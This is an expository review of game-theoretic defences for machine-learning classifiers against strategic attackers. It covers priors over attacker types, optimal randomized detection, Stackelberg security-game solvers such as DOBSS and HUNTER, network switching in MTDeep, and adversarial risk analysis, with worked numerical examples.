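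Guo and colleagues don't say at what variance the prior's spread starts to matter, but the one-feature game gives a rough idea. In the table below, the attacker's *c* takes one of two equally likely values whose mean is always 2, so the learner that uses only the mean always chooses *w* = 1.42. The losses are averages when the attacker responds to the weight the learner uses.

| Possible values of *c* | Weight using the whole prior | Loss using the whole prior | Loss using only the mean |
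|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 1.43 | 0.665 | **0.662** |
| 0.5 or 3.5 | 1.34 | **0.555** | 0.585 |
| 0.2 or 3.8 | 1.12 | **0.455** | 0.552 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.97 | **0.412** | 0.648 |

Ignoring the spread makes almost no difference when *c* is 1 or 3, even though one attacker is three times as motivated as the other. It starts to worsen the results when one type barely tampers, because the attacker's response changes fastest near *c* = 0.

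The Spambase results don't cleanly isolate this effect. Raising either parameter of a gamma prior raises both its mean and its variance, and a lognormal prior's mean grows with its variance parameter. Only the Gaussian prior lets the variance grow while the mean stays fixed, but it includes negative values of *c*. With a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, about 16% of the draws are negative. A negative *c* describes an attacker who wants the prediction to be far from its own target. If *c*‖w‖² is below −1, this attacker has no best response, because ever larger changes keep lowering its cost. The paper doesn't mention removing these draws.

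The simulated attackers also match the learner's assumptions exactly. Their weights come from the prior given to the learner, they have the assumed squared costs, and they follow the equilibrium rule. The experiment can therefore show that using a correct prior is better than ignoring it. Real spammers may have other aims or costs, and the experiment does not test a wrong prior.

### Deep networks

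The learner in all these results is a linear model. Ui proved that each player's payoff in a strictly monotone game must be strictly concave in that player's own action, so each player's cost must be strictly convex. With a deep neural network, the learner's loss is generally not convex in the weights, and the attacker's cost is generally not convex in the input data. The uniqueness theorems therefore do not apply.

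A deep network also has many sets of weights that give the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the order of the weights but not the predictions, so an equilibrium usually has many copies. These copies don't cause a problem, because the attacker's best response depends only on the predictions. But the game may also have equilibria with different predictions, and then the learner and the attacker can again prepare for different ones. Gradient methods still run on such a game, but they may stop at a point where neither side can lower its cost with a small change, though either could with a larger one.

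## The best classifier against a list of possible attackers

The learners in the previous two sections could choose only the weights of a linear model. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) let the learner use any classifier against an attacker of one of *m* types. The learner only has to detect attacks. The attacker writes its own message instead of altering an existing one, and honest users don't react to the classifier.

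A share pₐ of all messages are attacks, and an attack comes from type *i* with prior probability pᵢ. The attacker picks a message *v*, which could also be a card payment or a login attempt. The payoffs are:

- If an attack passes, the attacker gains uᵢ(v) and the defender loses the same amount.
- If the defender flags an attack, the attacker loses sᵢ(v) and the defender gains that amount.
- If the defender flags an honest message, it pays a false-alarm cost C(v).

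Honest users send message *v* with probability P₀(v). Both sides know all these quantities, but only the attacker knows its type.

An invented example with two possible messages, one discreet and one blatant, shows how the game works. Attacks make up 10% of traffic. Honest messages are discreet 70% of the time and blatant 30% of the time, and each false alarm costs 1. The attacker is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and gains nothing from a flagged message. Its gains from a message that passes are:

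| | Discreet | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 4 | 10 |
| Type B | 6 | 3 |

### From classifiers to detection probabilities

With two possible messages there are four filters, because the defender can flag both, either one or neither. With 19 yes-or-no features there are 524,288 possible messages, and the number of filters has more than 157,000 digits. The defender may also pick a filter at random, so in principle it has to choose a probability for each one.

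Roussillon and Loiseau first reduce this to one number per message. The payoffs depend only on the probability π(v) that the defender flags message *v*, whichever filters produce it. The expected gain of type *i* from sending *v* is

uᵢ(v) − π(v) (uᵢ(v) + sᵢ(v)).

The game is in effect zero-sum. The defender's loss equals the attacker's gain plus the loss from false alarms, which the attacker can't influence. Adding the false-alarm loss to the attacker's payoff therefore doesn't change its choices, and it makes the two payoffs opposites. It follows that the defender's equilibrium strategy is the one with the highest utility when every attacker type sends its most profitable message. This is less cautious than preparing for the worst type, because the defender averages over the types using its prior.

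The order of moves therefore does not affect the defender's best strategy, unlike in the regression game, where a learner who committed first chose a different weight. Several equilibria may exist, but any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker, so the two sides need not coordinate on one.

### A cap on what each type can gain

Suppose the defender wants to hold type *i* to a gain of at most Gᵢ. The expected gain above must then be no larger than Gᵢ for any message, which means that

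π(v) ≥ (uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (uᵢ(v) + sᵢ(v)).

This step requires uᵢ(v) + sᵢ(v) to be positive, so detection must always hurt the attacker. The defender needs the inequality to hold for every type, but flagging more often than necessary only adds false alarms. The smallest probability that enforces all the caps is

π_G(v) = max { 0, maxᵢ (uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (uᵢ(v) + sᵢ(v)) }.

The defender then looks for the caps G = (G₁, …, Gₘ) that maximise

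U(G) = −pₐ Σ pᵢGᵢ − (1 − pₐ) Σ C(v) P₀(v) π_G(v).

The first term is the expected loss from attacks and the second is the expected loss from false alarms. Lower caps reduce the first and increase the second. U is concave, so any local maximum a search finds is also a global maximum.

The *m* numbers are enough because, for every detection function π, there is one of the form π_G that is at least as good. Each type has a best gain against π. If the defender uses those gains as caps, π_G holds each type to the same gain as π does and flags no message more often.

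Under some combinations of caps, a type can't gain as much as its cap allows. In the example, holding type A's gain to 2 means flagging half of the discreet messages and 80% of the blatant ones. This also holds type B's gain to 3, so a cap of 6 for type B has no effect, and U(G) understates the defender's utility. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that at the maximum every type gains exactly its cap.

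The number of parameters is small only because the defender already knows the functions uᵢ and sᵢ, which determine which messages are suspicious. The caps set how strict to be with each type.

### The two-message example

In the example, the best caps are 4 for type A and 6 for type B. The formula gives a detection probability of 0 for discreet messages and (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6 for blatant ones. The table compares this strategy with the four ordinary filters, assuming each type plays its best response.

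| Strategy | Gain of type A | Gain of type B | False-alarm cost | Defender's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 | −0.800 |
| Flag blatant messages | 4 | 6 | 0.270 | −0.770 |
| Flag discreet messages | 10 | 3 | 0.630 | −1.280 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | −0.900 |
| Flag 60% of blatant messages | 4 | 6 | 0.162 | **−0.662** |

Starting from a filter that flags nothing, each percentage point of detection on blatant messages reduces the defender's losses to type A by 0.005 and adds 0.0027 in false alarms. At 60% detection, type A expects 4 from either kind of message, so flagging more blatant messages would no longer reduce its gain. To reduce that gain further, the defender would have to flag discreet messages too. Each percentage point of detection on discreet messages would require another 0.4 points on blatant ones to keep type A from switching. Together,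 these increases would reduce losses to type A by 0.005 but add 0.0074 in false alarms.

At equilibrium, type B always sends discreet messages and type A sends blatant ones 54% of the time. If type A sent blatant messages more often, the defender would want to flag them all, and if it sent them less often, the defender would want to let them through. For any message that the defender flags only some of the time, the gain from catching attacks equals the loss from false alarms.

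As in the regression game, preparing for an average attacker gives the defender a worse result. The average attacker would gain 5 from a discreet message and 6.5 from a blatant one. The defender then flags only 23% of blatant messages. Against the real types, the defender's utility is −0.747, because type A can now gain 7.7.

The best caps also depend on how common each type is. In an experiment by Roussillon and Loiseau, one type preferred high-numbered messages and the other preferred low-numbered ones. When the second type's share of attacks fell from 50% to 5%, it could send more profitable messages, while the first type was limited to less profitable ones. Catching a rare type prevents little loss overall, but the false alarms do as much harm as before.

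### Why the threshold is random

The defender can carry out any detection function by drawing a threshold *t* uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flagging a message if π_G(v) ≥ *t*. If π_G(v) = 0.6, the defender flags the message with probability 0.6.

No single filter is stable in the example. If the defender always flags blatant messages, type A sends only discreet ones, and the defender would do better to let blatant messages through. Once the defender lets them through, type A returns to sending them, and the defender would do better to flag them again.

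Randomising helps the defender because the attacker must choose its message before it knows the threshold. Thresholds up to 0.6 produce the filter that flags all blatant messages, and higher thresholds produce the filter that flags nothing. If type A could see each threshold in advance, the defender's average utility would be 0.6 × (−0.770) + 0.4 × (−0.800) = −0.782. Because type A knows only the probabilities, the defender gets −0.662, which is better than either filter gives on its own.

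Hiding the threshold helps the defender against type A, because type A's best message depends on whether blatant messages will pass. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any random classifier with two classes, some deterministic one does at least as well, but its attacker is different. That attacker can move an input only within a fixed distance and cares only about causing an error. Its best move is to the point where an error is most likely, and that point works at least as well as any other against every threshold, so it gains nothing from knowing the threshold. The deterministic classifier comes from the same kind of procedure as the random one, but with a fixed threshold.

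The deterministic classifier in that theorem may also be too complex for the defender to use. In one of the paper's examples, every linear classifier has an error rate of at least 1/3 under attack, but choosing between two linear classifiers with equal probability lowers the rate to 1/4. With more than two classes, randomising can help even if the defender can use any classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases where the improvement is large.

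Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study people who alter their data to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. The best random classifier is never worse than the best deterministic one, since a deterministic classifier is a special case. They show that it is strictly better if the best deterministic classifier makes some errors and two equally good classifiers exist that call for entirely different responses. Their proof assumes that an applicant's best response is also the most harmful to the learner. That makes sense for attackers, but a creditworthy applicant who alters an application to get accepted helps the learner avoid an error.

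In practice the defender has to draw a new threshold for each message, or attackers could discover the current one by probing. Even then, if the defender flags 60% of blatant messages, an attacker who sends five copies has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. The model treats each copy as a separate attack, so it does not cover an attacker who needs only one success.

### A very simple class of classifiers

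Once the caps are fixed, all the filters the defender uses rank messages in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. Roussillon and Loiseau describe this simplicity with the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. The filters can label a single message either way, but given two messages, none can flag the one with the lower π_G and pass the other, so the VC dimension is 1.

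The VC dimension of 1 applies when the caps are fixed. In the example, caps of 4 and 6 make blatant messages more suspicious than discreet ones, while caps of 10 and 3 reverse the order. If the caps can vary, the thresholds can label the two messages in all four ways. A defender who must learn the caps from data therefore chooses from a richer class of classifiers than a VC dimension of 1 suggests.

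When all the payoffs are linear in the features, each threshold corresponds to one linear classifier per attacker type, and the defender flags a message if at least one of these classifiers flags it.

### Finding the caps

If the defender knows every quantity in the game, it can find the caps and detection probabilities with a linear program:

maximise −pₐ Σ pᵢGᵢ − (1 − pₐ) Σ C(v) P₀(v) π(v)

subject to Gᵢ ≥ uᵢ(v) − π(v)(uᵢ(v) + sᵢ(v)) for every type *i* and message *v*,

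and 0 ≤ π(v) ≤ 1 for every *v*.

The program has a variable for every possible message, so it becomes too large when there are many features. It also requires P₀, the distribution of honest messages, which the defender may not know.

The second method replaces the full distribution with *N* labelled examples. An attack of type *i* contributes −Gᵢ to the objective, and an honest message contributes −C(v)π_G(v). The defender chooses the caps that maximise the average. The defender doesn't need to know P₀, the share of attacks, or the prior, because the sample reflects all three. But the labels must identify the type of each attack, and the defender must still know each type's payoffs for the honest messages in the sample.

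Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the probability of failing to find exactly optimal caps falls exponentially as *N* grows. This is possible because U is piecewise linear, so its maximum lies at a corner, and small errors in the estimated frequencies usually leave the best corner unchanged. The theorem does not include a rate for the exponential decline, which can be arbitrarily slow. In the worst case, the expected shortfall in utility shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

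The experiments included a game with 19 yes-or-no features, four attacker types and payoffs drawn at random between 10 and 20. In 200 runs at each sample size, training never found the exact optimum, because the corners depend on particular messages that a small sample is unlikely to contain. The trained filters still came close to the best possible utility with only 100 examples.

However, almost any cautious filter would have done well in this game. Attacks make up 10% of messages and gain at most 20, so a filter that flags nothing has a utility of about −2.00. If the four attacker types are equally common, the best possible utility is about −1.97. The paper scores a filter by dividing the smallest possible loss by the filter's actual loss, so flagging nothing would score about 98%.

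The third method learns the caps while messages arrive. After an attack by type *i*, the defender lowers Gᵢ by 1/√t, where *t* is the number of the round. After an honest message that it might have flagged, it raises the cap responsible, by an amount that depends on the cost of the false alarm. Over *T* rounds, the regret compared with the best fixed detection function is at most

D²√T/2 + (√T − ½)L².

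*D* is the distance between the lowest and highest possible sets of caps, and *L* is the larger of 1 and the highest value of C(v)/(uᵢ(v) + sᵢ(v)). Having more possible messages does not by itself increase either one. If the defender instead learned a separate probability for each message, D² would equal the number of messages, which is 524,288 with 19 features.

In the same random game, the regret after 50,000 rounds was below 5,000, and adding features made little difference. The bound was at least 150,000, or 3 per message, which is more than the 2 per message that a filter would lose by flagging nothing. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful at 50,000 rounds, although it grows more slowly than *T*. The method also requires the defender to learn the type of every attack afterwards, including those it let through. A defender without that feedback would have to infer the types from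 behaviour.

### Card payments

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated the method with 284,807 card payments made in Europe in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They used only the amount of each payment and assumed one type of attacker, who gains the full amount if the payment passes and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fraction *f* of the amount.

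With these payoffs, the probability of flagging a payment of €*a* is 1 − G/*a* if *a* is above the cap G, and zero otherwise. A fraudster therefore expects to gain G from any payment above the cap. As *f* rose from 0.006 to 0.074, the cap rose from about €70 to about €630, so the probability of flagging a €700 payment fell from about 0.9 to about 0.1.

In the formula for U, raising the cap G by €1 costs the bank pₐ in expected fraud and saves it (1 − pₐ)*f* times the share of honest payments above G. The bank sets the cap where these amounts are equal, which happens when that share is pₐ/((1 − pₐ)*f*). The share is 29% at the lower value of *f* and 2.3% at the higher one. If *f* is below about 0.0017, the bank should block everything.

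The example uses real amounts and a real fraud rate, but it replaces the actual frauds with a simulated fraudster, so it doesn't test whether the method would have caught them. It also doesn't test the use of a prior, because it has only one attacker type.

### When the defender knows the attacker

The model extends one from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016), in which the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. In that earlier model, the attacker receives a reward R(v) even if the defender detects the attack, but loses a fixed amount *c* when detected. This suits malware in an app store, which earns money until the store removes it, but as the paper points out, it does not suit spam, because a blocked email earns nothing.

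Under these payoffs, the formula for π_G reduces to (R(v) − G)/c, or zero if that is negative. The most rewarding attacks are the most suspicious whatever the cap, so the defender only needs thresholds on the attacker's reward. The probability of each threshold is proportional to the increase in reward from the level below. For example, with rewards from 0 to 100 and a detection cost of 120, each threshold inside the range the defender uses has a probability of 1/120. The attacker imitates honest users only among the more rewarding messages, and where detection is uncertain, it sends each message in proportion to how often honest users send it.

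This simple ranking no longer holds when the gain and the penalty can both vary with the message. Several attacker types make ranking messages harder still, since a message can be very rewarding for one type and nearly worthless for another. Dritsoula and colleagues noted that a second type of strategic attacker would change their game significantly and left that case out.

They also examined whether an extra feature is worth the resources needed to observe it. In their example, a network operator first counts how often a user accesses a valuable server, then secretly starts tracking how many of the user's other connections fail. The operator's payoff rises, but most of the improvement disappears once the attacker learns about the new feature and adapts. A defender who judges a feature by its performance against current attackers will therefore overestimate its value.

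### Known payoffs and matching losses

The prior in Roussillon and Loiseau's model covers only which attacker on the list is present. The defender must know how much each attacker would gain from every message if it passed and lose if the defender flagged it. A bank can estimate this from the amount of a payment. The value of a phishing email is much harder to estimate because it depends on what the sender does with a stolen password.

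The model also ties the attacker's gain to the defender's loss. Roussillon and Loiseau argue that this is reasonable for fraud, where the bank has to reimburse its customers, and that the results still hold if one is a fixed fraction of the other. The results fail if the fraction varies from message to message, for example if some spam earns its sender almost nothing but wastes hours of the recipients' time.

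For simultaneous play, the condition can be weaker. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that an attack can harm the defender more than it benefits the attacker without changing the equilibria, as long as the filter doesn't affect the extra harm. The same reasoning applies to the newer model, so only the difference that detection makes has to be the same for the attacker and the defender.

But the order of moves matters again with such extra harm. Suppose that every discreet attack in the two-message example lowers the defender's payoff by another 5, whether or not the defender flags it. The simultaneous equilibrium stays the same, and type A still sends discreet messages 46% of the time. A defender who commits first can do better by flagging slightly fewer than 60% of blatant messages. Type A then strictly prefers blatant messages and stops sending discreet ones, which raises the defender's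 payoff by about 0.115 per message.

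## Committing first against several attacker types

The last example, in which the defender gained by moving first, was a Bayesian leader–follower game. The defender announces a strategy, which may be random, and each attacker type then chooses its own best response. If the strategy is random, the attacker sees its probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. The two sides' payoffs need not sum to zero.

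In a small example from Yin and Tambe (2012), *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, a defender can guard one of two targets, and an attacker picks one to attack. The attacker is type A with probability 84% and type B with probability 16%. The types differ only in what they gain from attacking target 2 when it is unguarded.

| Payoff to | Target 1 guarded | Target 1 unguarded | Target 2 guarded | Target 2 unguarded |
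|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Type A | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Type B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the defender guards target 1 with probability *x* and target 2 otherwise. The defender's average payoff is then *x* from an attack on target 1 and 1 − 2*x* from an attack on target 2. Type A prefers target 1 when *x* is below 2/3, and type B prefers it when *x* is below 1/2.

At *x* = 1/2 the defender can get 0.5, with both types attacking target 1. If it raises *x* to 2/3, type B moves to target 2, but the defender does better against the more common type A. Its payoff is then 0.84 × 2/3 − 0.16 × 1/3 = 0.507, its maximum. Above 2/3 both types attack target 2, and the payoff drops below −0.33. The defender has to randomise to do this well, because always guarding target 2 gives it 0 and always guarding target 1 gives it −1.

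### Ties and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium

In general the defender chooses probabilities *xᵢ* for its actions *i*. If type *t* responds with *j*, the defender's payoff is Rₜ(i, j) and the attacker's is Cₜ(i, j). The defender's problem is to

maximise Σₜ p(t) Σᵢ xᵢ Rₜ(i, jₜ)

subject to the condition that, for every type *t*, the response jₜ maximises Σᵢ xᵢ Cₜ(i, j).

The solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which an attacker with several equally good responses picks the one that is best for the defender. Brückner and Scheffer instead assumed that the attacker picks the tied response that is most harmful to the learner.

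Ties matter because the best commitment often creates one. At *x* = 2/3, type A is indifferent between the targets, and if it chose target 2, the defender would get −0.33 instead of 0.507. Under the pessimistic rule, the example has no best commitment. The defender gets 0.503 at *x* = 0.66 and 0.506 at *x* = 0.666, and can always do a little better by moving closer to 2/3, but the payoff drops to −0.33 at 2/3 itself.

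*Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* describes friendly tie-breaking, where an indifferent attacker chooses the response the defender wants, as unlikely in practice. The usual justification for assuming it is that a tiny change in the commitment makes the attacker strictly prefer that response. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, shows that this justification can fail when attackers care about risk as well as average payoff.

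Moving slightly away from the tie protects the defender only if it knows the attacker's payoffs precisely. If type A gained 0.05 instead of 0 from an unguarded target 2, it would switch targets at *x* = 0.656, and a defender using 0.66 would get −0.32. (A later section deals with payoffs known only within intervals.)

### Why several types make the problem hard

Against a single attacker type, the defender can solve one linear program for each attacker response to find the best commitment among those that make the response optimal for the attacker. The defender then keeps the best of these solutions.

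With several types, the same method has to go through every combination of responses. The example has four:

- both types attack target 1, which gives the defender at most 0.5;
- type A attacks target 1 and type B target 2, which gives at most 0.507;
- type A attacks target 2 and type B target 1, which no commitment can bring about;
- both types attack target 2, which gives at most −0.33.

We can replace the attacker types with a single attacker whose actions are plans, each specifying a response for every type. If each of *K* types has *n* responses, there are *n* to the power *K* plans. Three types with ten responses each give 1,000 plans, and ten such types give ten billion.

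Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard, so neither this method nor any other can solve every such game in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) adds that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a good approximation either.

The difficulty disappears when each type's payoff is the opposite of the defender's. One number per type is then enough, as in Roussillon and Loiseau's game, and a single linear program finds the best commitment. With three types and ten responses, the program has 30 constraints. When interests are only partly opposed, the defender may want to steer each type towards a particular response, and must work out which combinations of responses are possible.

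### The DOBSS program

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, avoid listing the plans. Their method, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), gives each type its own set of yes-or-no variables. The variable qₜ(j) is 1 if type *t* chooses response *j* and 0 otherwise, and exactly one of them is 1 for each type. The defender's problem becomes:

maximise Σₜ p(t) Σᵢ Σⱼ Rₜ(i, j) xᵢ qₜ(j)

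subject to 0 ≤ aₜ − Σᵢ Cₜ(i, j) xᵢ ≤ (1 − qₜ(j)) M for every type *t* and response *j*.

Here *M* is a very large number and aₜ is the highest payoff type *t* can get. The left inequality makes aₜ at least as large as the payoff from every response. For the chosen response, qₜ(j) = 1, so the right side is zero and the payoff must equal aₜ. For all other responses, *M* is so large that the right inequality has no effect. The constraints therefore force each type to choose a best response.

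The attacker types can be treated separately because the combined attacker's payoff is the sum of the types' payoffs, weighted by the prior, and each type controls only its own part of the plan. A plan is therefore optimal exactly when every type's response is optimal for that type.

The objective multiplies *xᵢ* by qₜ(j), and solvers handle linear objectives much better, so DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable zₜ(i, j). For each type, these variables form a table whose entries sum to 1 and are zero outside the column of the chosen response. The row sums are the defender's probabilities, so they must be the same for all types. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of problem for commercial software.

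For three types with ten responses each, the program has 30 yes-or-no variables. They still allow 1,000 combinations, and in the worst case a solver has to examine all of them. Usually it can discard large groups after showing that none can beat a solution it has already found.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a game in which a guard patrols houses in some order and a robber chooses one house to rob. With two houses and 14 robber types, DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds, while the method with one linear program per plan took about 1,000 seconds. With four houses, the older method could handle only five types within 30 minutes, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under 400 seconds. With seven houses, even DOBSS solved almost no games with more than eight types within 30 minutes. DOBSS became the core of ARMOR, a system that schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los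 Angeles International Airport.

Yin and Tambe reported in 2012 that neither DOBSS nor its successors could handle more than about 50 types, even with five actions per player. Their algorithm, HUNTER, assigns responses to one type at a time. At each stage it solves a linear program that gives an upper bound on what the defender could still achieve, and discards the partial assignment if the bound is too low. Removing the yes-or-no requirement from DOBSS also gives an upper bound, but that bound is useless because it can be arbitrarily large.

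In the two-target example, HUNTER starts with no responses assigned and gets a bound of 0.56 at *x* = 2/3. This bound is too high because it uses a defender payoff of 0 against type B instead of −0.33. HUNTER then calculates the true payoff at *x* = 2/3, which is 0.507. If type B attacks target 1, the defender can get at most 0.5, so HUNTER drops that branch. If type B attacks target 2, the bound is 0.507, which the defender already gets at *x* = 2/3, so the search ends without assigning a response to type A. In larger games, HUNTER was orders of magnitude faster than earlier exact methods.

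All these methods rely on each type having a deterministic best response. A risk-averse attacker may strictly prefer to spread its attacks, and Sinha shows that even an approximate solution is then NP-hard to find.

### Switching between trained networks

A defender with several trained classifiers can commit to using each with a certain probability. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applies this to image recognition. The defender draws a network at random for each image. An attacker knows the networks and their probabilities but not which one is drawn, and has one attack designed for each network. Honest users simply submit their images. The prior is the share α of images that come from attackers.

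The defender had a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron and a recurrent network for classifying handwritten digits from MNIST. The attacks shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that most increased one network's error. The table shows the percentage of digits that each network still classified correctly.

| Network | No attack | Attack on convolutional | Attack on perceptron | Attack on recurrent |
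|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.1 | 11.6 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Perceptron | 98.3 | 36.4 | 2.0 | 38.1 |
| Recurrent | 98.7 | 35.7 | 24.1 | 9.7 |

If all images come from attackers, the best mix uses the convolutional network 27% of the time, the perceptron 6% and the recurrent network 67%. Under each of the three attacks, this mix classifies about 29% of the digits correctly. Any single network would classify at most 12% correctly against the attack designed for it.

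Sengupta and colleagues use the DOBSS formulation, but a plain linear program is enough to find the best mix of networks in this game. This is because the attacker's payoff is its success rate, the exact opposite of the defender's accuracy under attack. Honest users don't complicate the problem, since they have only one action and so only add to the value of the more accurate networks.

The defender also needs only a rough estimate of α, because the networks are almost equally accurate on honest images. Given the payoffs above, the defender should use only the convolutional network if α is below about 1.6%, and the full mix if α is above about 6%. The full mix lowers accuracy for honest users from 99.1% to 98.8%.

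The paper includes two more tests. One used six networks for the ImageNet photo collection, with attacks that add the same pattern to every photo. The other used networks that classify digits and were already trained on attacked images, and it added a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner. The next table gives the share of images misclassified under the most effective attack, calculated from the paper's payoffs.

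| Networks | Best single network | Equal probabilities | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 88% | 75% | **71%** |
| Photos, ordinary training | 78% | 65% | **58%** |
| Digits, trained on attacks | 20% | 23% | **16%** |

In the last row, choosing among the networks with equal probability is worse than using the best one alone, because it gives too much weight to a weak network. (The paper's text gives 24% for the best mix, which contradicts its payoffs.) The gain from 20% to 16% is uncertain, because Sengupta and colleagues tried the Carlini–Wagner attack on only 20 images, and the results for the two networks in the best mix differ by two images.

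Switching networks helps only to the extent that an attack on one fails against the others, and many attacks worked against more than one. The model also includes only attacks designed for a single network. An attacker who knows the mix could design one change that fools several networks, and adding such attacks to the list could lower the defender's guaranteed accuracy but not raise it.

### Classifiers hardened to different degrees

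In *Playing to Learn Better*, Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020) consider attackers of several strengths. The learner classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker replaces one, two or three characters in a review. The learner has three versions of the same neural network: one trained only on clean reviews, and two trained further on reviews with one or two replaced characters. Each version has a cost of use, which is higher for the two with further training.

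To choose among them, the learner plays repeatedly against a simulated attacker, searches ahead through possible sequences of moves, and updates its estimate of how common each strength is. In the tests, 98% of queries had the same strength. The table gives the percent accuracy for each version alone and for switching between versions under one of the paper's two search rules.

| Replaced characters | Clean version | Hardened on one | Hardened on two | Switching |
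|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9 | **94.3** | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 86.8 | **88.0** | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| 2 | 77.1 | 79.2 | **81.5** | 80.6 |
| 3 | 68.1 | 70.6 | **75.0** | 72.2 |

Switching was always less accurate than the version hardened on two characters. That version was the best or within 0.3 points of the best in every row, so the learner could always use it if only accuracy mattered. In MTDeep, by contrast, every network has an attack that defeats it, and randomising keeps the attacker from exploiting that weakness.

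The benefit of switching in Dasgupta and colleagues' game is therefore lower cost. But the three versions share one architecture, so they should cost about the same to run, and the learner has already done the extra training before the game begins. The game makes most sense for a learner whose stronger classifiers cost more per query, for example because they are larger.

The paper calls the attack strengths types, but in its model the attacker chooses a strength after seeing the learner's strategy. The strengths are types in Harsanyi's sense only if the attacker can't change them, as in tests with fixed frequencies.

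### Whether attackers see the commitment

Dasgupta and colleagues doubt that attackers would know how often the learner uses each classifier, even if they could reverse-engineer the classifiers. An attacker who can tell which classifier answered each query would still need about 400 queries to estimate one classifier's share of use to within five percentage points.

Simultaneous play is the better model when attackers act without such surveillance. Korzhyk and colleagues give the example of undercover patrols, which are hard to observe. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, point out that poachers attack often and put little effort into watching patrols beforehand. However, an attacker who doesn't see the defender's strategy must know the defender's payoffs to deduce it, while one who does see it needs to know only its own payoffs.

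The defender can ignore the question when both models recommend the same strategy, as they do in zero-sum games such as MTDeep. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many non-zero-sum games about guarding targets, every strategy that is optimal to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. Their proof requires that guarding a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker if the attacker strikes there, and that the attacker is of a single known type and attacks only one target. A guard who can cover several targets must also be free to cover only some of them. An air marshal on a round trip doesn't meet this last condition, because guarding the outward flight means guarding the return as well.

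The result can fail if the attacker hits two targets at once. In one of the paper's examples, the defender loses 11 if a sensitive target is attacked, or 10 if it is guarded, while a guard at either of two other targets reduces the loss from an attack there by 3. A defender who commits first guards the sensitive target two thirds of the time, so that the attacker chooses the other two. If both sides move simultaneously, guarding the sensitive target can't deter an attack and reduces the loss by only 1, so the defender never guards it.

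A second attacker type can also make the defender's best commitment differ from its equilibrium strategy, even if the attacker hits only one target. Suppose type A's share in the two-target example is 80% instead of 84%. Committing to *x* = 1/2 now gives the defender 0.5, while committing to *x* = 2/3 gives 0.467. Under simultaneous play, *x* = 2/3 is still the only equilibrium. The defender randomises only if two thirds of all attacks fall on target 1. Since type A makes up 80% of attackers, it must then divide its attacks between the targets, which it is willing to do only at *x* = 2/3.

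For a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching, Korzhyk and colleagues suggest a model in which the attacker sees the commitment with a given probability. In the 80/20 game, suppose that attackers who aren't watching expect *x* = 1/2, and that type A attacks target 1 and type B attacks target 2. Moving from 1/2 to 2/3 then lowers the defender's payoff by 0.033 if the attacker is watching and raises it by 0.067 if not. The defender should therefore commit to 1/2 if the probability of being watched is above two thirds, and play the simultaneous strategy of 2/3 if it is lower.

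## Modelling the attacker without a shared prior

A Bayesian equilibrium with simultaneous moves requires both sides to know the same prior, and to know that they share it. A spammer, for example, probably can't know what an email provider believes about spammers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) calls the shared prior unrealistic in security, where the two sides hide information from each other. Game theorists have developed Bayesian games without a common prior, but according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019) these methods have not been widely adopted.

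The objection is weaker when the defender commits first. The attacker then responds to what it sees, so the prior can be the defender's private opinion.

### Forecasting the attack

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks proposed an alternative called adversarial risk analysis in 2009. It advises only one side, here the learner, and treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event to forecast. The learner makes the forecast by working through the attacker's decision problem:

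1. List the changes the attacker could make to a message, with the attacker's gain if the message passes, its loss if the filter blocks it, and the cost of each change.
2. Put a probability distribution on every quantity the learner does not know. One of these is the attacker's own estimate of the chance that the filter will block a given message.
3. Draw one value from each distribution, find the change that would be best for an attacker with those values, and repeat many times. The share of draws in which a change comes out best is its forecast probability.
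4. Use the forecast in an ordinary Bayesian classification.

In the last step, the learner receives a message *x′* and considers every original *x* from which a spammer could have made it. It then compares

P(spam) Σₓ P(x → x′) P(x | spam) with P(honest) P(x′ | honest),

where P(x → x′) is the forecast probability that a spammer holding *x* turns it into *x′*. If missed spam and false alarms are equally bad, the learner blocks the message when the first number is larger. The 2004 filter of Dalvi and colleagues used a similar sum, but it assumed known costs, so each P(x → x′) was either 0 or 1.

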